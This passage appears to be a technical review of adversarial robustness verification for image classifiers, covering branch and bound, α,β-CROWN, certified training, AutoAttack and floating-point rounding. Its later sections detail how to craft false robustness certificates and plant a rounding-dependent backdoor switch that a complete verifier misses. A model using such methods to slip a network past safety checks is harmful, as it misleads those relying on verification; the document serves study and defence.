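Trying a = 1 and a = 0 separately is an instance of branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and computes a bound for each one. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier exact verifiers are special cases of it. It can use any sound method for the bounds, including CROWN. In the example it works as follows:

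1. Bound the margin over the whole square. The result is −0.02, which settles nothing.
2. Choose an unstable ReLU to split. The only one is the ReLU on z2.
3. Take the images with z2 ≥ 0. Here ReLU(z2) = z2, so the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 2·x2 − 0.5. Its minimum is 2 × 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.02.
4. Take the images with z2 < 0. Here ReLU(z2) = 0, so the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22.

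Every image in the square belongs to one of the two parts, and both bounds are positive, so the image is certified at radius 0.14. In a larger network, if a part's bound is still negative, the verifier splits that part again on another ReLU. It stops when every part has a positive bound or when it finds an adversarial example. At ε = 0.16, the part with z2 ≥ 0 contains the adversarial example (0.6, 0.24), whose margin is −0.02.

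Step 4 discarded some information. It used the lowest values of both pixels, 0.46 and 0.26, although z2 is positive there and that image belongs to the other part. This did no harm in the example, but in a deeper network it can make the bounds too loose and lead to unnecessary splits. There may also be combinations of splits that no image satisfies. Xu and colleagues point out that a verifier that does not use the split conditions can get a negative bound for such an empty part even after splitting every ReLU, and then it cannot finish the proof because it has nothing left to split. Their verifier calls a linear-programming solver to detect these cases.

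A verifier could split the pixels' ranges instead, but the number of parts grows very quickly with the number of pixels. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a ReLU's relaxation error as the area between the lines and the ReLU's graph. Splitting the ReLU reduces this area to zero because it fixes the ReLU's state.

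### How α,β-CROWN uses a GPU

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every part, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). CROWN's bounds consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can compute them for many parts at once. α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with the adjustable slopes α and a second set of numbers, β, which account for the split conditions that CROWN's bounds otherwise leave out.

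Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced the β values. For the part of the example with z2 < 0, the bound becomes

margin ≥ minimum over the square of [x1 + x2 − 0.5 + β(x1 − x2)], for any β ≥ 0

For every image in this part, x1 − x2 is negative, so the extra term can only lower the expression, and the bound stays valid. With β = 0 the bound is 0.22, as before. With β = 1 the expression simplifies to 2·x1 − 0.5 and the bound rises to 0.42, which is the exact minimum for this part. With β = 2 it falls to 0.34, which is worse but still valid. The program can therefore improve β by gradient steps and stop at any point with a valid bound. If l and u stay fixed, the best values of α and β give the same bound as the linear program. The program can also tighten l and u as it runs, which can give a better bound than a linear program that keeps them fixed.

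The same calculation detects parts that contain no images. At ε = 0.05, z2 is at least 0.1, so the part with z2 < 0 is empty. If a verifier computed a bound for that part anyway, it would get 0.5 + 0.1β for β above 1, which grows without limit as β increases. The bound can grow without limit only when no image satisfies the part's conditions, so the verifier can drop the part.

Bounds that take little compute allow many more splits. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older verifier based on linear programs on 100 verification problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem. Both methods used the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

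| Method | Mean number of branches | Mean time | Unfinished after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| β-CROWN | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better choice of splits | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

The GPU method explored about 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time. The method in the last row chooses which ReLU to split by first testing a few promising ones with quick bounds, which more than halved the number of branches.

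Branching helps most when relaxation alone gives loose bounds. On one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, CROWN, which uses relaxation alone, certified 1.0% of 200 test images. β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite verifier certified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. A PGD attack showed that no verifier could correctly certify more than 76.5%.

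*Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes linear bounds with branch and bound as the state-of-the-art approach. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition. Its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues says that it now also uses cutting planes and switches to a mixed-integer encoding for some smaller networks. Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches, came ninth of thirteen.

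### Why unstable ReLUs take time

Each split turns one part into two, so the number of parts can double with every unstable ReLU. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this doubling as the worst case for any exact verifier that treats the two states of a ReLU separately. Making ten more ReLUs stable therefore divides the worst-case number of parts by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

This number depends on the radius ε. In the example, z2 is never negative when ε is below 0.1, so both ReLUs are stable and CROWN's bound is exact without any split. At ε = 0.14, one ReLU is unstable, so the verifier needs two parts. In a large network, a larger radius widens the intervals throughout, which makes more ReLUs unstable and enlarges the triangles of those that were already unstable.

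In practice, verifiers rarely approach the worst case because they split a part only if its bound is not yet positive. On the small MNIST network, which has about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, MIPVerify explored a mean of only 1.9 branches per image, and none for at least half of the images. Images are difficult when their smallest margin is close to zero, because even a small relaxation error then makes the bound negative. This is one reason the number of unstable ReLUs predicts running time only roughly.

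### Loose bounds and false certificates

The four calculations can be written as formulas in ε, which show the largest radius each method can certify in the example:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.14 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.3 − 4ε | −0.26 | 0.075 |
| Lipschitz test with L = 4 | 0.3 − 4ε | −0.26 | 0.075 |
| CROWN | 0.4 − 3ε (for ε of at least 0.1) | −0.02 | 0.133 |
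| Branch and bound, or mixed-integer encoding | 0.3 − 2ε | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The image is robust at a radius of 0.14, but three of the four methods do not certify it. Maleki and colleagues call this a false negative.

A loose bound alone can make a verifier withhold certificates but cannot make it issue false ones. Let m be the true minimum of the margin over the ball and B the verifier's lower bound, so that B ≤ m. If the ball contains an adversarial example, then m ≤ 0, so B ≤ 0 and the verifier issues no certificate. The same holds for a branch-and-bound run that stops early, because the lowest bound among its remaining parts is still a valid lower bound for the whole ball.

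A certificate can be false only if B is greater than m, which can happen if the program rounds numbers carelessly or has a bug. The argument does not apply directly to randomized smoothing, which relies on statistical estimates.

Numerical precision starts to matter at the example's exact limit, ε = 0.15. There the attacker can reach the image (0.6, 0.25), for which the margin is 0.85 − 0.35 − 0.5 = 0. The two classes tie, so the image should not be certified, because a certificate requires a margin above zero. Jia and Rinard explain that MIPVerify certifies an image when the minimum it computes is positive, so an error in the last digit could determine whether it certifies this one. CROWN's bound at this radius is −0.05 and the interval bound is −0.30, both too far below zero for such a small error to change the result.

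## How robust are these classifiers under attack, and how much of it can be proved?

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are nearly equal. A network that Melis and colleagues trained in 2026 classifies 94.64% of test images correctly under a strong standard attack, and a verifier certifies 93.98% of them.

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are much further apart on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a very large adversarially trained network that kept about 74% accuracy under the same attack. The highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison of published methods is 40.39%, for a different network. Such a gap can include adversarial examples that the attack missed, robust inputs that the certification method failed to prove robust, and a real difference in robustness between the two networks.

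### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can miss nearby adversarial examples when the gradient gives no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. The thresholding defence on MNIST causes it.

A trivial change can cause it in any classifier. Suppose the correct class beats its only rival by a margin m. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is then

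log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + eᵐ). Now multiply both scores by 1,000. Every image keeps its label, so robust accuracy is exactly the same as before. But a margin of 0.3 becomes 300, and the slope shrinks to about −10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the slope as zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, stays at its starting point and finds nothing.

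Accuracy under attack can then be far above robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make such overestimates less common. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail to change its label:

1. A version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step sizes.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, which divides the margin by another difference between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 cancels out in this ratio, so the trick above no longer works.
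3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss in the ball.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a researcher cannot make a defence look better by choosing a poor step size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers trained to be robust. Because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack also does not adapt to a new kind of defence, and an attack designed for that defence may succeed where AutoAttack fails.

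The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the size of the network and the amount of training data. The 74% network was far larger than those in the certification literature and was trained on many generated images. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network common in certified training, reached only 41.62% under AutoAttack at the same radius.

### An overestimate from 2019

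Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, showed how much attacks can overestimate robustness. Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in each region of input space where no ReLU switches on or off. Finding the nearest adversarial example in the ℓ2 norm within one region is a convex problem that a computer can solve. Solving it for every region would find the nearest adversarial example overall, but there are far too many regions.

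The attack therefore searches at random. It starts from an image with a different label. It then repeatedly picks a random point near the closest adversarial example found so far, solves the problem in the region around that point, and keeps the solution if it is closer to the original image. On MNIST, it tried up to 500 regions from each of five starting images.

The table gives accuracy on 500 MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are older attacks that use gradients to look for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The second network was trained to be provably robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1.

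| Attack | Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | Provably robust (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| DeepFool | 91.8% | 64.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | 64.4% | 41.2% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 53.6% | 27.0% |
| Search over linear regions | 3.2% | 4.8% |

The adversarially trained network was almost as fragile to these changes as an ordinarily trained network, which kept 0.2% accuracy, although it had seemed to resist more than half of them under the older attacks. Ten thousand random restarts did not reveal this fragility, so many failed attempts by one kind of attack are weak evidence of robustness.

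The result does not contradict any ℓ∞ certificate. Changing a single pixel from black to white stays within an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.0 but goes far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The overestimate was for changes that no certificate covered, so attacks were the only evidence.

The errors were much smaller on CIFAR-10. For four provably robust networks, the new attack lowered the best earlier figure by at most 2.4 percentage points. Croce and colleagues suggest that even weak attacks do well on CIFAR-10 because its networks are less robust. The new attack took 150 hours for 500 images on one CIFAR-10 network, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

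### Certified training, from interval bounds to mixed losses

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the loss. For each rival class k, interval bound propagation gives a lower bound mₖ on the margin over the whole ball. The bound loss is the cross-entropy computed from these pessimistic margins:

L_bound = log(1 + Σₖ e^(−mₖ))

Lowering the bound loss raises all the margin bounds, and the image is certified once they are all positive. Early in training, the intervals are so wide that this loss is hard to reduce. Gowal and colleagues therefore started with the ordinary loss on unaltered images, then gradually increased ε and shifted the weight to the bound loss.

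CROWN-IBP trains with partly tighter bounds, using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. Methods that rely on tight bounds throughout have generally produced worse networks than interval training, although tighter bounds would seem better. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and so harder to minimise.

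Newer methods keep the intervals but weaken their influence. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two most successful ones. SABR runs PGD first, then computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked image. A smaller box gives narrower intervals, but they no longer cover the whole ball. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the bound loss:

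L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_bound

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. The best α can be very small because the bound loss is often much larger than the attack loss. For example, if L_attack were 0.5 and L_bound were 50, α = 0.004 would give a total loss of 0.498 + 0.2, and the bound would contribute more than a quarter of it.

De Palma used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. A smaller α puts less weight on the bound during training and leaves more for the verifier to prove afterwards. In earlier experiments by De Palma and colleagues, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of test images for an MTL-IBP network at 2/255, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, where training put more weight on the bound, it raised the figure only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

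Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP minimises a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. This does not affect the certificates, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher here is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It is accurate but hard to certify.

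De Palma's method, CC-Dist, works on features, the values that enter the network's last layer. It penalises the distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered image and the student's features on the attacked one, and uses interval bounds on the student's features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, works on the class probabilities. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered image.

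The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the student's best margin between them is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. Ordinary adversarial training has no finite target, because a larger margin for the correct class always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes their loss smoother.

Their comparison of published results on CIFAR-10 gives these figures, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

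| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

At 2/255, switching from interval training to mixed losses raised certified accuracy by more than eight points. At 8/255, the five methods for ReLU networks differ by at most 0.6 points in certified accuracy, and the newer ones mainly improve clean accuracy.

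The benefit of distillation also shrinks at the larger radius. De Palma trained six networks with CC-Dist and six with the same loss but no teacher. At 2/255, the teacher raised mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 the means were 34.89% and 35.05%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

### Lipschitz networks at the larger radius

SortNet is ahead at 8/255 because its layers are designed so that they cannot enlarge an ℓ∞ change. Changing every pixel by at most ε therefore changes each class score by at most ε. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and the Lipschitz test certifies any image whose margin exceeds 2ε, or about 0.063 at 8/255.

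If its certificates are sound, SortNet is more robust than De Palma's CC-Dist network at 8/255, not just easier to certify. CC-Dist scored 36.80% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is at most that, while SortNet's is at least 40.39%. Even the adversarially trained CNN-7, which scored 41.62% under AutoAttack, can be at most 1.23 points more robust than SortNet, although its clean accuracy is 23 points higher. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, and notes that others have improved SortNet further by training it on generated images.

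### The range that timeouts leave

When a complete verifier runs out of time on an image, the image counts as a failure in certified accuracy, even though the network may be robust on it. Counting these timeouts as successes instead gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues also report timeouts for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, in addition to the two at 2/255 already mentioned. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed them as a benchmark for the 2026 verification competition, trained all four with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN again had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

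| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

The robust accuracy of the first network is thus between 66.04% and 72.62%, provided the verifier is sound and its counterexamples are real. The width of this range depends on the verifier and its time limit. For the wide network at 2/255, the verifier used about 400 hours of computing time on the undecided images alone.

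At 2/255, either the standard network or the wide one could be the more robust. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network's upper limit is two points higher, so their ranges overlap. At 8/255 the ranges are much narrower but still overlap slightly.

### How much of the gap is real fragility?

The timeouts also show how much of the gap between clean and certified accuracy is undecided. For the standard CNN-7 at 2/255, the gap is 17.50 points. The verifier found adversarial examples for 10.92 of these points and timed out on the other 6.58, where the network could be either fragile or robust. At 8/255 the gap is 21.70 points, of which adversarial examples account for 20.36 and timeouts for only 1.34. A perfect verifier would therefore add little at the larger radius, and only a better network could raise certified accuracy by much.

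Adversarially trained networks are a different case. De Palma compared each CC-Dist student with its teacher, giving the verifier up to 600 seconds per image on the first 500 test images:

| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
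| 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, AutoAttack found adversarial examples that cut the teacher's accuracy by 36.54 points, to 41.62%. The verifier certified none of the images the teacher still classified correctly, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41.62%. The student's robust accuracy is known to within about one point.

The teacher is hard to certify because adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds. The loss has no term that keeps the bounds narrow, so many ReLUs remain unstable and their relaxation errors build up from layer to layer.

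Results on an easier network suggest that a gap between PGD accuracy and certified accuracy can come mostly from the difficulty of proving robustness. On the adversarially trained MNIST network that Wang and colleagues tested, branch and bound certified more than 90% of the images that had survived PGD but that CROWN alone could not certify. That network was small enough for branch and bound to work, and the same proportion may not hold for a CNN-7.

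Networks on which attack and proof nearly agree offer a further clue. The AD-CERT network at 8/255 scored 36.69% under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.84%, so at least 97% of the images that survived the attack were robust. The share was at least 95% at 2/255 and at least 99% on MNIST at 0.3. AutoAttack therefore missed few vulnerable images on these networks. But certified training gave them narrow bounds, which may also make them easier to attack accurately, and the 2019 results are a reason not to assume that an attack works equally well on every network.

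### Why single figures mislead

Most papers represent each training method by one network, although changing the method's settings can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy at 2/255 and CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy, so neither is better on both. A fair comparison needs each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

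Kaulen and colleagues computed these fronts for interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, including learning rates, training schedules and loss weights. To save time, the search used incomplete verifiers. The researchers then checked a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

The search improved many published results, and some of the largest gains went to older methods. At 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP from its published 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy to 76.78% and 59.86%. Some of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP had come from poor settings for the older methods. SABR and MTL-IBP still did best at this radius, with SABR stronger on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly stronger on certified accuracy.

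At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. One network from plain interval training, a 2018 method, had slightly higher certified accuracy than an MTL-IBP network (35.35% compared with 35.27%) but about three points lower clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the progress of interval-based methods has stalled at this radius. On MNIST at 0.3, the search found an interval-trained network with 94.00% certified accuracy, compared with 93.98% for AD-CERT.

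Rerunning a competitor's method can also change its score. De Palma reported 64.60% certified accuracy for CC-Dist at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they ran it with their own teacher and software. They say the teacher is the main remaining difference and that more tuning might narrow the gap. The competition's standard CNN-7, trained with MTL-IBP, has higher clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 than was published for either distillation method. The ranking of these methods is therefore much less certain than it looks from scores given to two decimal places.

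Many of the figures are probably also too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings using test-set results. De Palma states that he did so to match earlier work, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. When they chose settings using images held out from the training set, every front at 2/255 was worse.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that they could make the time limit for verification much shorter without changing which networks were on the CIFAR-10 fronts. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

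## Can rounding errors make a certificate false?

Rounding can make a certificate false, as Jia and Rinard showed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Computers store most numbers approximately, so a network's scores differ slightly from those exact arithmetic would give. The difference is usually far too small to affect a label. But if the margin falls almost to zero somewhere in the ball, a tiny error can change its sign and therefore the label.

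The risk from rounding errors depends on what an attacker controls. An attacker who can choose only the images must find one whose smallest margin over the perturbation ball is almost zero. If the attacker also supplies the network, they can design it so that rounding changes the labels of ordinary images.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of additions

Most networks compute in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. It works like scientific notation in base two, with 24 significant binary digits. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53 binary digits. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold, which introduces a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision.

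The gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 1 and 2, single-precision numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, they are 2 apart, so the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1. That sum lies halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴. The order of additions therefore matters:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

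A neuron in the first layer of a fully connected MNIST network adds 784 products. One program may add them from left to right, while another adds them in blocks and then sums the block totals. The numbers in ordinary networks are far smaller than 2²⁴, so the results usually differ only in their last digits. Still, a network's scores depend on the software and hardware that run it as well as on its weights.

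Jia and Rinard showed these rounding errors by changing one pixel of a certified image by up to a millionth. No ReLU changed state, so the exact scores would have changed linearly, but the computed scores jumped irregularly.

Murray points out that rounding affects certification both when the network classifies an image and when the verifier computes its bound.

Rounding errors can make a certificate false only if the smallest margin in the ball is smaller than the errors. If rounding shifts the computed margins by at most 0.00001, the label is safe when the smallest margin is 0.02 but may not be when it is 0.000001. The two-pixel network used earlier to compare verifiers is an extreme case at a radius of 0.15, where its smallest margin is exactly zero.

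### Images at the edge of robustness

Jia and Rinard let the attacker control the images but not the network. They used Xiao and colleagues' small convolutional architecture and trained it with PGD and the penalty for unstable ReLUs. MIPVerify, the complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, proved the MNIST network robust on 94.63% of test images at ε = 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network on 44.73% at ε = 2/255. Jia and Rinard then drew 32 images at random from those that passed for each dataset.

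They then built a new image from each one in three steps:

1. They dimmed the image by multiplying every pixel by the same number, and searched for the brightness at which MIPVerify only just certified it. Reducing that number by less than 10⁻⁷ made the certificate disappear.
2. They used the verifier to find the point in the dimmed image's ball where the margin was smallest. According to the verifier, the margin there was barely positive.
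3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that point, ran the real network each time, and kept the changes that lowered its margin. The point always stayed inside the ball.

The dimming step works because the smallest margin changes continuously with brightness. The margin is positive for the original image and stops being positive once the image is dark enough, so some brightness in between brings it as close to zero as the attacker likes.

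The random changes in the last step exploit the irregular jumps in the scores. Near the chosen point, the exact margin is slightly positive, but rounding pushes some computed margins below zero. Each program rounds differently, so the researchers searched separately for each of five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 images gave a false certificate.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
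|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |
| **Total out of 160** | **16** | **66** |

In total, 320 attempts produced 82 false certificates. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. In 18 cases the random search was unnecessary, because the point that the verifier had marked as safe already had a negative margin when the network ran.

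The experiment shows that MIPVerify can certify a ball that contains an adversarial example. It does not show that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates are false, because the researchers deliberately placed every starting image at the edge of robustness, where a certificate is most likely to fail. It also did not refute any of the certificates behind the 94.63% and 44.73%, since none of the 82 certificates was for an original test image.

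Many of the failures occurred because MIPVerify became extremely slow near the edge and ran out of time before reaching it, leaving a margin too large for rounding to overcome. The search succeeded whenever the running network's margin at the starting point was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. The largest margin it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

CROWN, a looser verifier that replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines, issued no false certificates on the same dimmed images. It proved the MNIST network robust on 29 of the 32 original images but on none of the dimmed ones, where its bound was too low for a certificate. This protection is accidental, because nothing guarantees that the looseness of a bound exceeds the rounding error.

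### Choosing the radius instead of the image

An attacker can also reach the edge by leaving the image unchanged and choosing the radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) uses this method on test images, with distance measured in the ℓ2 norm.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, whose score is w·x + b. The exact distance from an image x to the point where the label changes is

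R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A computer evaluates this formula with rounding errors, so the computed radius is sometimes slightly too large. The attack moves the image towards the other class by the computed radius, then tries thousands of points that differ only in the last digits. For one MNIST image, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. The attack found an adversarial example at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924.

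The distance is also rounded, so it is hard to judge whether such a point lies inside the ball. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. The lenient test used the distance as ordinary software computes it. The strict test used an upper bound on the exact distance, so any point that passed was certainly inside.

The experiment used 45 linear classifiers trained on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. Under the lenient test, the attack found at least one false certificate for 44 of them, with a highest success rate of 23.24%. Under the strict test, it succeeded against 11 classifiers, with a highest rate of 0.16%. Most of the successes under the lenient test therefore depended on rounding in the measured distance as well as in the certificate.

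For neural networks, Jin and colleagues took small steps from each test image until the label changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify the image at exactly that distance. Any such certificate would be false. β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) for a two-class network, zeros versus ones, with one hidden unit. A mixed-integer verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) for a ten-class network with 100 hidden units.

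These rates apply only to radii chosen to sit at an adversarial example. The networks were small and not robustly trained, and the experiments used only the lenient test. The 15.83% may also include errors other than rounding, since mixed-integer solvers usually accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. A published certified accuracy uses one fixed radius for every image, such as 0.1 or 8/255, and very few images have their nearest adversarial example at almost exactly that distance.

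The same study reports success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. That figure came from certificates based on 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies and the same amount of noise, the rate fell to 4.79%, which suggests that random variation in the vote explains much of the higher figure.

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give clearer evidence that rounding can make smoothing certificates false. They constructed a case in which the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8, and they used the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected method runs at essentially the same speed as the standard one for images with whole-number colour levels, and it gave very similar certificates on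 the classifiers they tested.

### Ordinary images at the usual radii

Neither kind of attack shows whether rounding affects the certificates that researchers normally publish. Murray checked this for the Lipschitz test, which certifies an image if its margin exceeds the Lipschitz constant L times the radius ε. Murray used a certifier from Tobler and colleagues that has a computer-checked proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so only the network could introduce rounding errors.

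The first search allowed any image and any radius. It started from a test image and moved in a straight line until the label changed, then moved back along that line until it had two nearly identical images with different labels. Murray stopped after collecting 30 false certificates for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. Repeating the search with the same networks in other number formats showed that the radii depend on numerical precision.

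| Format in which the network runs | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| Half precision, 16 bits | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision, 32 bits | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision, 64 bits | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The networks' usual ℓ2 radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. In single precision, the false certificates therefore involve changes tens of thousands of times smaller than those the certificates are meant to cover.

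The second search, run under ordinary conditions, used a PGD attack to look within the usual radius of every certified test image for another valid image file that the network labelled differently. It found none for any of the three networks.

Most images pass the Lipschitz test with room to spare. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.50 and L·ε is 0.45. Rounding would have to shift the margins by more than 0.05 in total to make the certificate false, and usually by even more, because L is usually larger than the network's real sensitivity. Rounding errors in ordinary single-precision networks are far smaller.

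The search found no false certificates, and it is the most direct test of ordinary certificates among these experiments. It could have missed some, as any attack can, and it covered only fully connected networks, ℓ2 balls and a verifier that is looser than a complete one.

### When the attacker supplies the network

The protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. This could happen if a company or regulator accepts networks from outside and uses a verifier to decide whether they are safe.

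Murray altered the three networks by adding large constants that cancel exactly in real arithmetic. The certifier's results stayed essentially the same because these additions do not affect the Lipschitz constant. In single precision, however, the cancellation leaves rounding errors, which on MNIST were about a million times larger than before. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original.

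The PGD search that had found nothing on the original networks now refuted certificates for unaltered test images at the usual radii:

| Dataset | Certificates refuted | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum counts, because the search may have missed cases. Both images in each pair are valid 8-bit files, so accepting only valid image files would not prevent the attack.

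A hidden switch can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added such a switch to an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter's method had trained to be provably robust. A faint mark in one corner of the image activates the switch, which shifts the predicted digit by one. The switch depends on the order in which numbers are added. It works in the order the running network uses, but rounding hides its effect inside the verifier MIPVerify.

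MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images at ε = 0.1, the same figure as for the network without the switch. The true figure was 100%, because an attacker can add the mark to any test image without leaving the ball around it. On simpler networks built on the same principle, the verifier gave the wrong answer with each of three different solvers.

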